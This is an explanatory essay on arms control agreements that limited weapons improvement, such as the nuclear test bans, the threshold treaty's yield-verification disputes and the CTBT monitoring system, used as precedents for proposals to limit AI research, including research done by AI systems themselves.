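# Arms control limits on weapons improvement as precedents for limiting AI research

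## What it means to limit improvement rather than numbers

In arms control, states agree to restrict the weapons they develop, build, hold or use. The best-known agreements capped the number of missiles, warheads or bombers. A smaller group restricted the work of making weapons better. Governments have agreed not to explode nuclear devices above a certain size, not to flight-test certain missiles, not to develop certain kinds of missile defence and, in Iran's case, to limit work on more advanced machines for enriching uranium. These agreements matter again because some people now want to restrict AI research, above all research that AI systems do themselves.

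A quantitative limit caps how many weapons, launchers or other items a state may hold. A qualitative limit restricts improvements to a weapon or an enabling technology, however many the state holds. The Washington naval conference of 1921–22 produced both kinds, as Gessert and Cover (1976) recount in *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments*, a study for the US arms control agency. The leading naval powers set a quantitative limit by fixing ratios for the total tonnage of their largest warships, and a qualitative limit by capping the calibre of those ships' main guns. A navy could not add a ship once it reached its tonnage ceiling, but the limit on guns applied whatever the navy's size.

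Limits on improvement and limits on numbers overlap. Gessert and Cover pointed out that a ban on an improvement amounts to a cap of zero on the improved weapon, and that every numerical cap depends on a description of what counts. A treaty that caps heavy bombers, for example, has to define "heavy bomber". Most treaties therefore mix the two kinds of limit, and people disagree about which dominates. Christopher Ford, a former senior US arms control official, argued in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* (2021) that the first big US-Soviet agreements of the 1970s, on offensive missiles (SALT) and anti-ballistic missile defences (the ABM Treaty), mainly limited the scale of armament and not its type. That fits SALT better than the ABM Treaty, which also restricted some stages of research and development.

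### The stages of work

A new weapon passes through five stages. In research, scientists find out whether an idea works. In development, engineers turn it into a design and build prototypes. Testing shows how the prototypes perform, production makes copies of the weapon, and deployment delivers them to the armed forces. A treaty can begin its ban at any of these stages.

There are good reasons to set limits early. Gessert and Cover observed that once military leaders have accepted a design, production looks like the rational next step, because the state gets no return on its research spending until then. Lamberth and Scharre add in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a preemptive ban may sometimes be easier to agree on, because armed forces do not yet rely on the weapon for defence.

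Negotiators nonetheless usually began the ban at the first stage a rival could observe, which was rarely research. Research happens indoors, and much of it looks the same whether or not it leads to a weapon. Gessert and Cover judged it the hardest stage to verify. Long-range missile tests need a range so large that other states can watch from outside it. For that reason, Gessert and Cover thought it feasible to limit the number and location of such tests, but probably not feasible to limit tests of smaller weapons. Production was generally easier to verify than research and development, though not always easier than testing.

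Governments trying to win approval at home for a numerical treaty also often promised to maintain or even increase military research. Even the most restrictive limit that Dudzinsky and Digby (1976) described, in a RAND study also called *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments*, covered development, testing, production and deployment, but not research.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a warning about restricting earlier stages of weapons work than anyone can observe. It prohibited development as well as production and stockpiling, but created no inspectorate. Ford notes that the Soviet Union unlawfully kept its programme.

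### Checking, breakout and dual use

One of the three main ways states check on each other is through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismometers, radars and other remote sensors. States can use them without anyone's permission, and SALT and the ABM Treaty relied on them. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter, a critic of most arms control theory, wrote in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974) that the SALT agreements would have been infeasible without them.

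In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a place where a violation is suspected or could occur. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention both provide for such inspections.

Declarations are a state's own statements about what it has or plans, which others can compare with what they see. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024), for example, describes a proposal by Linton Brooks, a former head of the US nuclear weapons agency. Under it, the United States and Russia would exchange plans for the numbers and locations of their missile defence interceptors over, say, ten years, update them annually, and give perhaps three years' notice of any change.

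Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, describe a trade-off in which the transparency that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses for the other side to exploit. The trade-off is probably worse for limits on improvement than for limits on numbers, because checking what a laboratory is working on reveals the research itself, which is more than an inspector learns by counting silos.

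Detection also has to come in time to respond to a breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a forbidden capability. In a mathematical model of arming by the political scientist James Fearon, two evenly matched states may arm until a one-period "break out" would no longer make attack worthwhile. Under a qualitative limit, how quickly a state can break out depends heavily on how much of the earlier work stayed legal. A state that may research a weapon and build prototypes, but not deploy it, is much closer to having it than a state that stopped at the research stage.

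Another problem is dual use, meaning that the same technology has both civilian and military uses. When League of Nations negotiators discussed limits on air power in 1926–27, they had to contend with civil aircraft, which states could convert for war. Countries with large civil aviation industries therefore had a way around any limit on air forces.

Gessert and Cover boiled all this down to four questions, and thought a limit feasible only if the answer to every one was yes:

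1. Is the forbidden thing distinctive enough that nothing left uncontrolled could do the same job?
2. Can governments control it well enough to answer for it?
3. Can an outsider verify compliance, or discover violations, reliably and in time?
4. If a party cheats or withdraws, can the others enforce the agreement or at least respond in time?

### The case for limiting improvement

Numerical caps redirect competition rather than ending it, most obviously toward quality. Gessert and Cover listed the usual reasons why competition between industrial states had already shifted that way: states can afford only so many forces, technology seems to offer almost unlimited improvements, and better weapons bring obvious military advantages. A treaty ceiling strengthens the first reason, because a state at its ceiling can gain strength only by improving its weapons or by building kinds the treaty does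 not cover. For example, the Washington conference limited battleships but left cruisers largely unrestricted, and by 1927 Britain and the United States were in a cruiser race.

A sudden advance can also be dangerous in itself. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *Arms Races* (1958) that war becomes more likely just before military superiority passes from one side to the other. The side about to lose its lead may fight to prevent the change, or may let it happen and then provoke a war by trying to undo it.

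His account of the first ironclads shows how quickly a country can lose its lead. Britain had long kept a navy about 50% larger than France's. France laid down its first armoured warships in 1858, while the British Admiralty kept ordering timber. By May 1861 France had fifteen ironclads built or under construction, and Britain had seven. A treaty that fixed the old ratio in wooden battleships would have been of little use by then. Britain regained the lead by 1866, with nineteen ironclads to France's thirteen, and the two countries did not go to war.

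Nuclear strategists later described this worry in terms of stability, roughly the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. The historian Benjamin Wilson, quoted in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, thinks much of the history of arms control debates after 1960 could be told as a quarrel over which policies were stabilizing. Dudzinsky and Digby listed eliminating "catastrophic instabilities" among the incentives for qualitative limits, along with greater security and savings.

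Gessert and Cover were less worried about the danger. They looked only at non-nuclear weapons and concluded that constant US-Soviet competition in quality was stabilizing overall, because it kept the effect of any one development small. The competition was also very expensive, and they thought saving money was probably the most distinctive benefit a qualitative limit could offer.

Some of the enthusiasm for limiting weapons improvement was self-interested. Russian and Soviet leaders, who usually lagged behind the West in military technology, often called for bans on new weapons or on weapons they did not yet have, according to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*. If everyone's weapons were of the same quality, Russia's size would give it an advantage. A leading state therefore has good reason to consider what a rival would gain when that rival proposes to halt improvement.

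### The case against

Huntington thought qualitative arms races less likely to end in war than quantitative ones. According to Wohlstetter, he reasoned that innovation lets a government redeploy its arms budget instead of enlarging it, which avoids some of the strains that lead to war. A ban on improvement may then push states to build more of the weapons they already have. A limit on quality alone therefore has the same weakness as a limit on numbers alone, because states can shift their effort to whatever it leaves unrestricted.

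The more serious objection is that some improvements make weapons safer. Wohlstetter's examples include fail-safe procedures, which keep a false alarm or a communications failure from starting a war, and permissive action links, which stop a local crew from arming a weapon without a release from a remote command centre. Missile submarines and hardened silos made forces harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so commanders had less reason to fire on a warning.

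He also had figures. Between about 1960 and 1972 the number of US strategic offensive warheads rose by roughly half, but their average explosive yield fell by a factor of four and a half. Analysts compare such forces by "equivalent megatonnage", which raises each weapon's yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds, because a large bomb wastes much of its energy on ground it has already flattened. An eight-megaton bomb counts as 4, and eight one-megaton bombs count as 8. A rough calculation from the averages gives

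1.5 × (1/4.5)^(2/3) ≈ 0.55,

which agrees with Wohlstetter's finding that the area the force could devastate had fallen by about half. Annual spending on US strategic forces, in 1974 dollars, went from over $19 billion in the peak years around 1960 to $6.77 billion in 1974.

Herman Kahn, founder of the Hudson Institute, used the same kind of evidence against a proposed freeze on nuclear weapons. In *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* (1984), he argued that the shift from bombers to missiles in the 1960s had made the world safer because the missiles of that time were less vulnerable and less prone to accidents. A freeze would have blocked such changes.

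These arguments refute the claim that innovation always makes things worse, but they are a much weaker case against banning one particular improvement. Wohlstetter conceded that a single change can both help and harm, as when better reconnaissance helps a state verify a treaty and also find targets. His figures cover only American forces, and a smaller devastated area does not show whether more accurate missiles made either side more tempted to strike first.

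Negotiators also have to define what they are limiting. The League's negotiators could not agree whether to measure air power by engine horsepower, by the load aircraft could lift or by numbers of personnel, and Ford notes that each measure had supporters whose own air forces it suited. Even an agreed definition can be too narrow to achieve its purpose. Before the First World War, the European powers outlawed poison gas released from projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters instead, which Lamberth and Scharre describe as technically allowable. The later ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem by forbidding weapons designed to blind, whatever their power or other specifications.

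Verification is another problem. Kahn thought no freeze could be reliably verified. Péczeli argues more narrowly that many newer military technologies, a category in which she includes AI, are impossible to count, ill-suited to inspection and practically invisible to national technical means. She would restrict the most dangerous uses of these technologies but not their development.

### AI research done by AI systems

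In automated AI research, AI systems design, code, run and interpret the experiments that improve AI. If the resulting systems do this work better, and their successors better still, this is called recursive self-improvement. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a computing pioneer's prediction in the 1960s of an "intelligence explosion", set off by machines that could design better machines.

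A good part of the work has already moved to AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives unusually detailed figures from a leading company. In mid-August, its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. OpenAI also reported that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

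The ratio measures hours of running time, not discoveries. People still set the priorities and judge the results, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, partly because computing power remains a bottleneck. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" such research.

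Much of what AI researchers produce is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. Counting chips or models, the obvious things to count in AI, would not capture this progress. A data centre can produce a much stronger system in December than in January with the same number of chips.

The number of chips also doesn't show what they are used for. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power used for Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% within a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total in the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

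The number of models released is a poor measure of AI progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found fewer notable models released in 2025 than the year before, although the computing power behind such models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. A count of releases also misses models that a company builds and uses only internally. A cap on chips would slow research, since experiments need computing power. But it would be a quantitative limit, and researchers, human or automated, could still look for ways to do more with the chips they had.

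### Six questions for each case

Whether a limit on improvement itself could do better is partly a historical matter. The same six questions apply to the nuclear test bans, the missile flight-test rules, the ABM Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal:

- What exactly did the agreement forbid?
- At which stage of work did the ban begin?
- How did its supporters justify it?
- How did the parties check compliance?
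- What improvement continued anyway, legally or otherwise?
- How did the limit end, if it did?

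## The partial and threshold nuclear test bans, 1958 to 1990

A nuclear test mainly shows designers whether a device's yield, the energy it releases, matches their calculations. In the 1950s the two could differ greatly. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific, code-named Bravo. Its designers expected it to release as much energy as 8 million tons of TNT (8 megatons), but it released 15 megatons.

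Test measurements also help explain why a design did better or worse than expected. Much of the improvement designers wanted was in the ratio of yield to weight, since a lighter bomb of the same power fits on a smaller missile. Without tests, they could still do calculations and build prototypes, but the armed forces would have had to rely on a weapon that had never been tested. A test ban is therefore a qualitative limit that begins at the testing stage and leaves earlier work legal.

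Officials expected a ban on all tests to slow weapons improvement. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified records (Burr and Montford, 2003), includes a memorandum of about July 1962 from Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary. He advised that such a ban would slow the growth of yield-to-weight ratios on both sides and would probably favour the United States because it was ahead. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had taken a similar view in 1958, though it noted that the smallest and lightest American weapons had not yet reached their best performance.

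The Soviet Union, the weaker side, had called for a test ban since the mid-1950s, but some American experts wanted one too, because it would preserve the US lead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the US armed services, disagreed. They thought the United States could keep its superiority only through "an energetic test program in all environments".

### The moratorium

Fallout from Bravo landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and gave its crew radiation sickness. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, interest in a test ban began with this accident. In 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on tests.

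Before agreeing to a test ban, governments wanted to know whether they could detect cheating, so scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958. They studied detecting tests by sampling the air for debris, listening for sound waves, recording seismic waves and picking up electromagnetic signals. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and how the decision to send inspectors would be made.

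The day after the experts finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October 1958 and then stopped.

The moratorium consisted of parallel promises, with no control posts or inspectors. In April 1961 the head of the CIA could not tell Kennedy whether the Soviet Union was cheating, and said it would be a "matter of luck" whether US intelligence noticed a small test. The promises were also easy to drop. Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing from the end of 1959, though it held off. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later.

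The pause probably didn't hold back either side for long. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, including a 50-megaton Soviet bomb. By comparison, they and Britain had conducted 231 atmospheric tests in the six years from 1953 to 1958. By October 1961, US Air Force advisers had a list of experimental warheads they wanted to test, including designs that the armed forces later put on Pershing and Minuteman missiles. The list suggests that design work had continued during the pause.

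### Three inspections or seven

Meanwhile, negotiations on a permanent ban had stalled over underground tests, because their seismic waves could be mistaken for those of earthquakes. Explosions in the atmosphere are hard to hide, and American acoustic sensors picked up the first Soviet test of 1961 almost at once.

Late in 1958, after studying data from recent American underground tests, US Air Force analysts reported that explosions would be much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. Their estimate of the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union was far too high, which made detection look harder than it was. Soviet negotiators correctly disputed the figures, but the Air Force had classified the work so heavily that several years passed before a review found the error. In the meantime George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, relied on the same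 figures when he told the president that the United States would have to inspect about 1,715 seismic events a year to have more than a negligible chance of catching one of a series of tests below five kilotons.

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, also pointed out that a country could hide a test by muffling it in a large cavity, a method known as decoupling. By his theory, this could make a 100-kiloton test look like one of half a kiloton. A scientific panel found the theory sound but the method impractical, since a 10-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres. The Office of Technology Assessment later estimated that decoupling could reduce the signal by no more than about 70-fold, and by only seven- to tenfold for high-frequency waves. It did not think the method credible above 10 kilotons.

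Inspectors could visit the site of a doubtful event and look for signs of a test, so the two sides began to argue about how many visits a year each would accept. The positions below come from Burr and Montford and from Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

| Date | US and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none from November |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
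| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The original American figure was set at about a fifth of the unidentified seismic events above a certain size, but by 1963 the numbers were mostly political. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on lessons for AI agreements, Daley (2026) argues that three and seven each reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate, and that neither came from a seismologist. Kennedy was privately willing to settle for five, but the Soviets would not go above three.

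By 1962 American research had shown that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than Washington had believed. The finding did not settle the dispute over inspections, because Soviet negotiators took it as proof that inspections were unnecessary, while Kennedy's advisers still wanted them as a deterrent.

The quarrel was also about espionage. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called the inspection plan a way to bring in spies, and later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. He had some reason for suspicion, since Eisenhower had privately valued the idea of getting "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union, apart from their use in checking a ban.

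### What the 1963 treaty achieved

Leaving out underground tests made the inspection dispute irrelevant, because each party could check the others' compliance with its own sensors. Khrushchev had rejected that compromise until July 1963, when he proposed it himself, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text before the end of the month. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, on 5 August. It bans all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, whatever their purpose, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*.

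Supporters hoped the treaty would end fallout, discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons and slow the arms race. A US government study in 2001 tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 American deaths. The treaty was most successful at reducing fallout, because the three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China did not sign. France then exploded 50 devices in the atmosphere over the South Pacific, and China held 23 atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980.

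The effect on proliferation is harder to judge. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nothing like that happened. But the treaty did not stop China, the country that worried him most. India signed it and still exploded its first device, underground, in 1974. Some of Kennedy's advisers had foreseen that a new nuclear power could develop a bomb with underground tests alone.

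The treaty did little to slow the arms race. In a speech quoted by the Nuclear Museum, Kennedy had said that a treaty outlawing nuclear tests would "check the spiraling arms race", but he was then still seeking a ban on all tests. McNamara had pointed out in his 1962 memorandum that a ban limited to the atmosphere would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The Joint Chiefs made continued testing one of their conditions for supporting the treaty. Until 1993, the United States also kept ships, aircraft and staff ready to resume atmospheric tests, at a cost of between $1.6 billion and $3 billion.

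The number of tests did not fall after the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment counted more than 1,600 nuclear explosions worldwide between 1954 and the end of 1987. Subtracting the tests of the 1950s and the burst of 1961–62 leaves more than 1,000 post-treaty tests, or over 40 a year. The first three nuclear powers had averaged about 39 atmospheric tests a year from 1953 to 1958. The later figure includes France, China and India, so the comparison is rough, but the office's chart of tests by country also shows no overall decline.

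The United States also continued to develop new warheads after 1963. These included the W68 for the Poseidon submarine missile and the W76 for the Trident, both of which it tested underground. In 1971 it exploded the warhead of the Spartan missile-defence interceptor beneath Amchitka Island in Alaska, with a yield of close to five megatons.

The treaty did hinder weapons designers to some extent. Underground tests were more expensive, and a 50-megaton bomb was far too large to test that way. No one knows how much further designers would have got without the treaty. But they mostly switched to underground tests, the only kind still legal, and these turned out to be good enough for most of what they wanted. Any limit on one method of testing encourages a similar shift, unless the methods still allowed are much worse.

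### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict underground tests as well. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty forbade underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, more than eleven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the US delegation in Geneva, had already suggested an underground threshold of 100 or 150 kilotons in December 1959.

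The argument for the limit was that it would stop either side from testing weapons near or above a megaton. Many tests in the previous decade had exceeded 150 kilotons, according to the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions for civil engineering because, as the U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* explains, a peaceful nuclear explosive uses essentially the same technology as a weapon.

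The threshold would not take effect until 1976, so both countries had almost two years to finish larger tests. After that, designers could still develop larger weapons by testing them at reduced yield and calculating how they would perform at full yield. The American W88 warhead, which entered production in the late 1980s, has an estimated yield of about 475 kilotons, three times the test limit. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that test restrictions had not limited the development of new types of warhead.

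### How large was a Soviet test?

The threshold also required monitors to estimate the yield of explosions thousands of kilometres away. Under the 1963 treaty, they only had to decide whether an explosion had taken place in a forbidden environment.

Seismologists measure the size of an event on a logarithmic scale, where an increase of one means a wave ten times as large. The magnitude most useful here, written *mb*, comes from P waves, the compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this relation for large explosions at the Nevada test site, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

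log₁₀ *Y* = 1.25 *mb* − 4.95

The logarithm of 150 is about 2.176. The magnitude of a test exactly at the limit is therefore

*mb* = (2.176 + 4.95) / 1.25 ≈ 5.70.

After 1976, the largest tests at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan rose from magnitude 5.8 to 6.2. The Nevada formula converts magnitude 6.2 to about 630 kilotons, more than four times the limit.

But the rock beneath the two sites is very different. Nevada lies in a geologically young region, and the hot, perhaps partly molten rock deep below it absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The rock beneath the Kazakh site is old, cold and solid, so it transmits the waves well. The same bomb looks bigger in Kazakhstan. To use the Nevada formula on a Soviet test, a seismologist first has to subtract a correction from the magnitude, and the estimated yield depends heavily on its size:

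| Correction | Magnitude after correction | Estimated yield of a magnitude 6.2 Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | about 630 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 6.00 | about 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 5.85 | about 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 5.75 | about 173 kilotons |

The US government adopted 0.20 in 1977. Evernden and Marsh thought the evidence available then supported a value of at least 0.40 for the Kazakh site, and they preferred 0.45. One reason was that P waves from the site travelled unusually quickly, a sign of cold rock. Another was that surface waves, which largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada, gave much lower yields for the same Soviet tests.

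An older Soviet explosion offers a separate check. In January 1965 Soviet engineers used a nuclear device to dig a reservoir at the Kazakh site, and later published its crater measurements. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at the Shagan River*, used a rule in which the crater's radius is 51 metres times the yield raised to the power 1/3.4. The radius was 204 metres, so the yield was

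(204 / 51)^3.4 ≈ 111 kilotons.

They put the magnitude at 6.00, after adding 0.13 because an explosion that breaks the surface gives a weaker signal. Evernden and Marsh's formula gives a magnitude of about 5.60 for a 111-kiloton test in Nevada. The difference is 0.40, twice the correction that Washington adopted in 1977. Without the 0.13 adjustment it would be only 0.27, and this is just one explosion, so it is stronger evidence that the official correction was too low than it is for any particular alternative.

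In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the treaty. Evernden and Marsh blamed such claims on inadequate correction for the difference between the test sites. They also said the government had refused to accept studies from its own Defense Department in the early 1970s that showed this difference.

The Office of Technology Assessment did not find the accusation persuasive either. After a small correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. Random error should produce such results, because about half of the tests conducted right at the limit will measure above it. Given the uncertainty that the US government usually quoted, a 150-kiloton explosion could plausibly measure anywhere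 from 75 to 300 kilotons. Statistical studies of the whole series of Soviet tests, including work at the Livermore weapons laboratory, found a pattern consistent with compliance.

The increase in magnitudes after 1976 could also be innocent, because the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site. This does not prove that every Soviet test was legal. Even with their preferred correction, Evernden and Marsh estimated that five large explosions averaged about 175 kilotons, which they thought could reflect rock conditions or small errors in the formula. If the tests did exceed the limit by 25 kilotons, that would be a much less serious violation than exceeding it by several hundred.

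### The Joint Verification Experiment

The best remedy was to measure a few explosions of known yield at the Soviet site and adjust the formula to fit. The 1974 treaty provided for these calibration explosions and an exchange of geological data, but only after ratification. The US Senate had not approved ratification, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately enough. Even after ratification, the treaty would have given the United States no independent way to check the yields the Soviet Union reported.

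The Reagan administration wanted a more direct method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it from the bottom up. The speed at which the cable shortens shows how fast the shock wave is expanding, and therefore how powerful the explosion was. For a 150-kiloton test, this narrows the plausible range to roughly 115 to 195 kilotons.

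In July 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed that each side measure a test at the other's site, using both CORRTEX and seismic instruments. The two governments had failed to agree on a handful of inspections a year in 1963, but they carried out these measurements in August and September 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment. American scientists set up their equipment beside a Soviet bomb in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists set up theirs beside an American bomb in Nevada.

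The Office of Technology Assessment had argued before the experiment that seismic measurements could be about as accurate as CORRTEX once the site was calibrated, without requiring foreign staff at every test. CORRTEX also could not detect a secret explosion, because it needed the tester's cooperation. But the visits gave each government an on-site measurement made by its own people, which neither had in 1974.

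In June 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules that provided for both kinds of measurement. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists, more than sixteen years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test that October. The United States held its last in September 1992, four years before diplomats completed a treaty banning tests of any size.

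## The comprehensive test ban and weapons work by computer simulation

The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* bans nuclear explosions of every size, including underground ones. Its preamble is unusually explicit about the aim of limiting improvement. It states that ending testing serves disarmament by "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons" and by ending the development of advanced new types.

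The obligation in Article I is much narrower. Each party promises not to set off a nuclear explosion, whether to test a weapon or for any other purpose, and not to encourage or join in anyone else's. The treaty bans only tests that involve a nuclear explosion and, like the earlier test bans, leaves design work legal.

Some governments noticed the gap during the negotiations. Thirteen countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico and Pakistan, proposed a preamble stating that the treaty "should end" the qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The nuclear powers would accept only the weaker "constraining". The stronger word would probably have made little practical difference, since a preamble states aims and creates no duties of its own. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* on the Federation of American Scientists' website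 describes the limits on improvement as effects of ending nuclear explosions.

### How small is zero?

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, so the nuclear powers had to agree separately on how small a test could be. The Clinton administration dropped the idea of a one-kiloton threshold in 1993, but its definition of "zero" still allowed nuclear yields of up to 1.8 kilograms of TNT equivalent, according to the Acronym Institute. The figure came from safety tests in which engineers set off a warhead's chemical explosive at a single point, as a fire or crash might, to check that it produced almost no nuclear yield. Britain and France wanted to keep a right to safety tests "in exceptional circumstances". The US Energy Department, which runs the weapons laboratories, would vouch for the arsenal for only ten years without tests, so Washington also asked for an easy exit from the treaty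 after ten years.

Other countries objected strongly to the exit clause, and the United States dropped it at the beginning of 1995. That April, Britain and France stopped seeking an exception for safety tests. Later that year, the United States and France committed to a zero-yield treaty, which would ban nuclear explosions of any size, as Johnson (2009) recounts in *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations.

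Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, explains that negotiators understood "zero yield" to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger round. An experiment in which the reaction dies away is "subcritical" and legal, even if it uses plutonium and high explosive. A physicist at the site can tell whether an experiment stayed subcritical, but nobody can see this from another country.

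### India's objection

India had proposed a halt to testing in 1954, but by 1996 it was the treaty's leading opponent. Its government complained that the text set no timetable for disarmament and left the nuclear powers free to refine their weapons in laboratories. Countries with decades of test data could keep working on their weapons through computer simulation, but India, which had tested only once, could not.

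This described the treaty accurately. Negotiators could also have written a broader ban, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did forbid computer modelling of nuclear explosives. But India had its own weapons programme to protect. In May 1998 it tested several devices, and its government said the results would improve its computer simulations and help it carry out subcritical experiments if it chose to.

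The Geneva conference made decisions by consensus, and its test ban talks ended in August 1996 without reaching one, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026). Supporters then took the treaty text to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by majority vote.

India was harder to bypass in bringing the treaty into force, because all 44 states listed in its second annex must ratify it first. The list was meant to include every country with significant nuclear technology, and it gives each of them a veto. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Nine of the 44 ratifications were missing at the end of 2008, and nine are missing now, because Indonesia has since ratified and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but are not parties, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

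Outside that group, support is close to universal. The treaty had 178 ratifications in February 2026, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). The CTBTO is the organisation preparing to enforce the treaty. Tonga also ratified it in July. Countries that have only signed have a weaker duty under general treaty law not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

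### The monitoring system

The treaty's International Monitoring System is operating although the treaty is not in force. When complete, it will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* gives the planned numbers below, and CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the numbers in service.

| Type of station | What it picks up | Planned | Certified by the end of 2025 |
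|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, as a supplement | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |

Seismometers can detect an underground explosion, but they can't easily distinguish a nuclear test from a large chemical explosion. Radioactive gas leaking from the site can show that the explosion was nuclear. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was small, and the treaty's monitoring network was only about 60% complete, but twenty stations still detected it, some of them through its radioactivity. The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, the last in 2017.

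The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere in the world, which Floyd puts at roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield. It can identify smaller ones near old test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of past explosions. Two specialists whom Liang quotes think this could bring the limit down to a few tons in some places. But the treaty forbids even the 1.8-kilogram explosions that the United States once wanted to permit, and 500 tonnes is about 280,000 times that size.

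Much of the network's design is older than the negotiations. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an account by one of the participants, traces it to two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson. They left a 1973 expert meeting convinced that occasional meetings would lead nowhere and that the work needed a standing body with a clear mandate. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, which included scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union, India and many other countries.

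The group left diplomats to decide whether to ban tests and worked on how countries could pool their seismic data. At first, each station was to send only a short summary of every signal (its arrival time, frequency and strength) over the weather services' telex links, and to provide full recordings on request. The group tried this worldwide in 1984. In a second trial in 1991, stations also exchanged full recordings, and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them. A third trial began in January 1995, with plans for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, not far from the treaty's final numbers.

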